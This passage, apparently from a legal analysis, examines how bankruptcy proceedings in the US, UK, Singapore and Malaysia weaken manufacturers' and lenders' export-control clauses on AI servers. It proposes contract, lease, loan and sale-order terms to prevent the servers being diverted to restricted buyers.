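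The Hangzhou-owned bidder would repay the lender in full and leave the neocloud's owners $3.6 million. This complicates the earlier argument that lenders discourage diversion because they could lose their collateral. A lender owed more than the servers would fetch in a lawful sale also gains from an unlawful one if it goes undetected.

It has much more to lose than the owners, though. The maximum civil penalty for a $36 million sale is $72 million, and a bank can pay it. If the authorities would also take the lender's $32.4 million, the highest risk of capture at which the sale pays is:

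**(32.4 − 27.0) / (32.4 + 72.0) ≈ 5%**

The insolvent neocloud's owners, by contrast, stand to gain from the unlawful sale unless they are certain to be caught. A solvent lender with a veto over the buyer is therefore a useful safeguard. A small credit fund with few other assets would be less reliable.

### How US bankruptcy law weakens the clauses

A foreign company can use US bankruptcy law if it has property in the United States, and courts have accepted amounts as small as a deposit with a law firm. Owners of specialised hardware have filed there. The bitcoin miner Poolin filed for bankruptcy in New Jersey with more than $173 million of liabilities and a plan to sell assets, and partly blamed China's ban on mining, according to Law360's *Crypto Miner Poolin Hits Ch. 11 After China Ban, Market Slump*.

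A filing under Chapter 11, the usual procedure for rescuing a company, triggers an automatic stay under section 362 of the Bankruptcy Code. The stay forbids creditors to seize the company's property or enforce their security without the court's permission. By its terms, the stay covers property anywhere in the world, but a Malaysian lender with no business in the United States might ignore it. If the lender seized the servers before the filing, merely keeping them doesn't breach the stay's ban on taking control of the company's property, as the Supreme Court held in *City of Chicago v. Fulton* (2021). The neocloud can still ask the court to order their return.

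The stay gives the neocloud time to find a lawful buyer or wait for a licence. But the lender can demand protection against the collateral's falling value, here about $1 million a month. If the neocloud can't provide it, the court may lift the stay.

Section 365(e) makes most ipso facto clauses unenforceable after a bankruptcy filing, so the manufacturer can't end or change a contract that both sides still have to perform merely because the neocloud is insolvent, has filed for bankruptcy or has a trustee. A clause that adds weekly location reports after a missed payment might also fail if it first takes effect after the filing, because it changes the contract on account of the neocloud's finances. The manufacturer could avoid the problem by requiring weekly reports from the start.

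There are exceptions. A lender doesn't have to advance more money to a bankrupt borrower. The owner of a patent or copyright can sometimes enforce an ipso facto clause in a licence, because other law already lets the owner refuse a new licensee. The clauses in Nvidia's software licence might therefore be more likely to remain enforceable in bankruptcy than those in a manufacturer's terms of sale.

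Under CoreWeave's credit agreement, bankruptcy is a default that can make the loan due early, in some cases automatically. In a US bankruptcy, this does little more than set the amount the lenders can claim, because the stay still prevents them from collecting it.

Section 365 also lets the company reject a contract that both sides still have to perform. Rejection counts as a breach just before the filing, so the manufacturer becomes an unsecured creditor with a claim for damages. *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019) held that rejection doesn't undo rights the other side has already received. But that ruling protected a licensee, and it does little for a manufacturer that has received only promises. In this example, even the Hangzhou bid leaves only $3.6 million after the lender's claim, and the dealer's bid leaves nothing.

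The manufacturer could ask the court to block a sale that breaks its consent clause, but the model clause weakens that request by letting the manufacturer recover everything the buyer received for the goods. A court could take this as evidence that money is an adequate substitute for consent and treat the consent right as an ordinary claim. The contract should state that money would not repair the harm from an unapproved transfer, although a court need not agree.

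If the manufacturer has delivered every server and promised no further support, only one side still owes anything, so there may be nothing left to reject. The result is much the same, because breaking the promise produces an unsecured claim.

Section 363(f) lets the company sell assets free of other parties' interests in them if one of five conditions is met, most commonly that the party holding the interest consents. The lender is owed more than the servers are worth, so in practice the sale needs the lender's agreement. A resale limit is probably a contractual promise rather than an interest in the servers, but sale orders typically free the assets from claims as well as interests. A buyer can therefore expect to take the servers free of the manufacturer's terms on consent, inspection and reporting unless it agrees to them.

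The best public example is the ATop Tech case, where the judge approved the sale "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" (from the order's title, as cited by Stewart) and the transfer of certain contracts to the buyer in the same order. Such sales can take as little as 30 to 90 days, according to Compute Law Blog's *Distressed AI data centers and bankruptcy*, so a manufacturer has to object quickly. Once a sale to a good-faith buyer closes, an appeal usually can't reverse it.

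### What a bankruptcy court cannot remove

A sale order can remove a lender's charge, but it can't grant an export licence. The EAR still apply to the servers, the company, its trustee and the buyer. The company's managers can't reject the regulations as they could a contract.

Lawyers often cite 28 U.S.C. 959(b) for a trustee's duty to obey the law. The statute requires a trustee, or managers who stay in charge during a bankruptcy, to run the property under the "valid laws of the State in which such property is situated". That wording refers to state law and fits servers in Malaysia poorly, so the EAR themselves are the better basis for the duty.

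The automatic stay doesn't stop the government from using its regulatory powers. Under section 362(b)(4), BIS can investigate the company, refuse a licence and bring a penalty case, but it can't collect a fine outside the bankruptcy process. Criminal prosecutions also continue. Fines for violations committed after the bankruptcy filing may rank ahead of ordinary creditors' claims, as in the *N.P. Mining* case.

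Enforcement is harder when a Malaysian liquidator sells the servers under Malaysian law. BIS can threaten to restrict the buyer, but it can't make a Malaysian court stop the sale. Malaysian law helps with exports, because since July 2025 it has required a permit to send American high-performance AI chips abroad, but it doesn't require that permit for a sale within the country, such as from Johor Bahru to Kuala Lumpur.

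### Different rules in Britain, Singapore and Malaysia

| Country | Repossession during a court-supervised rescue | Termination because of insolvency |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Needs the court's permission | Generally barred |
| United Kingdom | In administration, needs the administrator's or court's permission | Suppliers generally barred; lenders exempt |
| Singapore | In judicial management, needs the manager's or court's permission | Barred in judicial management and some debt restructurings, but not in liquidation |
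| Malaysia | Restricted in judicial management, but a secured lender can usually block that process | Barred for certain essential supplies; otherwise usually possible |

Under British law, a manufacturer can lose its right to terminate by waiting. If an inspection fails in March and the manufacturer has not terminated by the time the neocloud enters administration in April, it generally loses the right to terminate for that failure while the administration lasts. It can still act on a new breach in May. Singapore's rule is narrower, because it bars termination only when insolvency or the proceeding is the sole reason.

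The Malaysian neocloud's home courts may therefore be the most favourable to a manufacturer with an ipso facto clause. A 2024 reform protects supplies of essential goods and services, so the manufacturer would need to check whether server support counts as essential. Those courts also give the lender the most freedom to act, so it could sell the servers before anyone has traced the buyer's owners. Liquidators in all three countries can disclaim an unprofitable contract, with much the same effect as rejection in the United States.

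### Terms that can still work

A termination right is more likely to survive if it depends on what happens to the servers:

> The Seller may suspend support or end this contract if an inspection finds Goods missing, the Buyer refuses an inspection, or the end user or end use changes without consent. The Buyer's insolvency alone gives the Seller no such right.

This wording avoids section 365(e) because a healthy company could break the same terms. The automatic stay still applies, so after a US bankruptcy filing the manufacturer should get the court's permission before ending the contract. If the neocloud wants to keep the contract, it generally has to fix earlier breaches, which gives the manufacturer some leverage to get missing reports or an inspection that was refused. But the neocloud can reject the contract if it no longer needs support.

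Leasing gives the manufacturer or a finance company a better claim, because the neocloud never owns the servers. In a US bankruptcy, the neocloud must either keep the lease and pay the rent or give the servers back. The automatic stay delays their return, but a sale can't normally transfer ownership that the neocloud doesn't have.

US courts look at the economics of a lease as well as its name. If the neocloud can't cancel a five-year lease and the servers will be almost worthless when it ends, a court may decide that the neocloud really bought them on credit. The same can happen if the neocloud has an option to buy them for a token price. A three-year lease with the option priced at market value would be safer, since the servers in the example still have 28% of their value when it ends.

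A large leasing market may soon exist. Pinsent Masons' *AI chip financing* describes a $500 billion arrangement in which finance vehicles buy Nvidia chips and lease them out, while Nvidia guarantees that the chips will keep at least 25% of their original value. After three years, the $100 million of servers in the example are worth $28.2 million against debt of $32.4 million, but the guarantee would pay nothing because their value is still above 25%. After four years, it would pay $6.5 million. The guarantee therefore protects lenders from a collapse in prices, but doesn't cover the shortfall in the middle of the loan.

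Pinsent Masons warns that leases must settle who handles export compliance, who signs the end-user certificate and what happens when the chips go to a new customer. Moving them to a new customer in the same country is itself an in-country transfer. Repossession may also be expensive. According to Wallstreetcn's *Musk's "Financial Skills* (2025), the vehicle that leases chips to xAI can rent or sell them to others if xAI no longer needs them, but moving them out of xAI's data centre would be costly.

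Retained title, where the seller remains the owner until the buyer pays, is much less effective. US law treats it as a security interest for the unpaid price. In Britain, Singapore and Malaysia, the seller can remain the owner, but a court-supervised rescue can still delay repossession. When a bank lends the neocloud the money to pay on delivery, the manufacturer loses title at that point, years before the neocloud gets into financial trouble.

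The loan agreement is a better place for export terms because the lender has the power to seize and sell:

> The Borrower will comply with the EAR and give the Lender a copy of every licence for the Goods. No person may take possession of, operate or buy the Goods until any required licence has been granted. No company with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country may acquire the loan, direct the security agent or choose a receiver. The manufacturer may enforce this clause.

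The third sentence stops the Hangzhou-owned fund from acquiring the lender's rights by buying the debt. The last sentence is necessary because a lender could otherwise waive the clause to accept the $36 million bid, although under Malaysian law the manufacturer itself would have to sign the agreement. The clause excludes only buyers to whom the lender could not lawfully sell, which answers a lender's possible objection that it shrinks the market.

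Lenders already collect some of the information they would need to detect diversion. CoreWeave's credit agreement has standard forms for reporting on operations, construction and installation, and a schedule of government approvals. Clifford Chance describes newer loans with live performance monitoring that let a lender stop funding purchases when a trigger is reached. A lender could add server locations and tenants' owners to those reports, but it would then have to act on what it learned.

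A list of eligible buyers, agreed when the loan is made, would save time in a default. CoreWeave has a similar arrangement for tenants. It said one of its loans lets it rent capacity to new customers when existing contracts end, subject to criteria in the credit agreement. For a sale, the list should include several dealers with US headquarters and a rule for adding others. A single approved dealer could offer just $100,000 per server, and the lender would lose another $9 million compared with the bid in the example. The receiver must recheck each dealer's ownership before the sale, because a company that qualified three years earlier may have a new parent.

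A bankruptcy judge isn't bound by that list and may prefer a higher bid. The lender, the manufacturer or the government should therefore ask for the limits in the bidding rules, before anyone makes an offer, and again in the sale order:

> The sale may not close until the Purchaser files a copy of any licence the EAR require, or a sworn statement explaining why none is required. The Purchaser accepts the resale, remote-access and inspection terms in the schedule, and the manufacturer may enforce them. Nothing in this order limits the power of the United States to enforce export law.

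The order would bind a buyer who had never dealt with the manufacturer, and the court could punish a breach as contempt. The order would also make it riskier to give false information about the buyer's parent company. The manufacturer has to persuade the judge that the extra terms are worth any reduction in price, which is easiest when the terms only require proof of a licence.

BIS could also raise the matter itself. Keach and colleagues note that the government has filed notices in some Chapter 11 cases saying it might review a sale on foreign-investment grounds. With little effort, BIS could warn every bidder by filing a similar notice about export licences.

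The order's main weakness is that a contempt ruling may have little effect on a buyer in Kuala Lumpur with no assets in the United States. The manufacturer should therefore ask for a deposit in a US account, which the buyer recovers in stages as it passes inspections. A 10% deposit on the $29.7 million bid would be about $3 million, or $16,500 per server. That is enough to encourage an honest buyer to keep its records up to date, but far too little to deter one that can resell each server in Shenzhen for several times what it paid.
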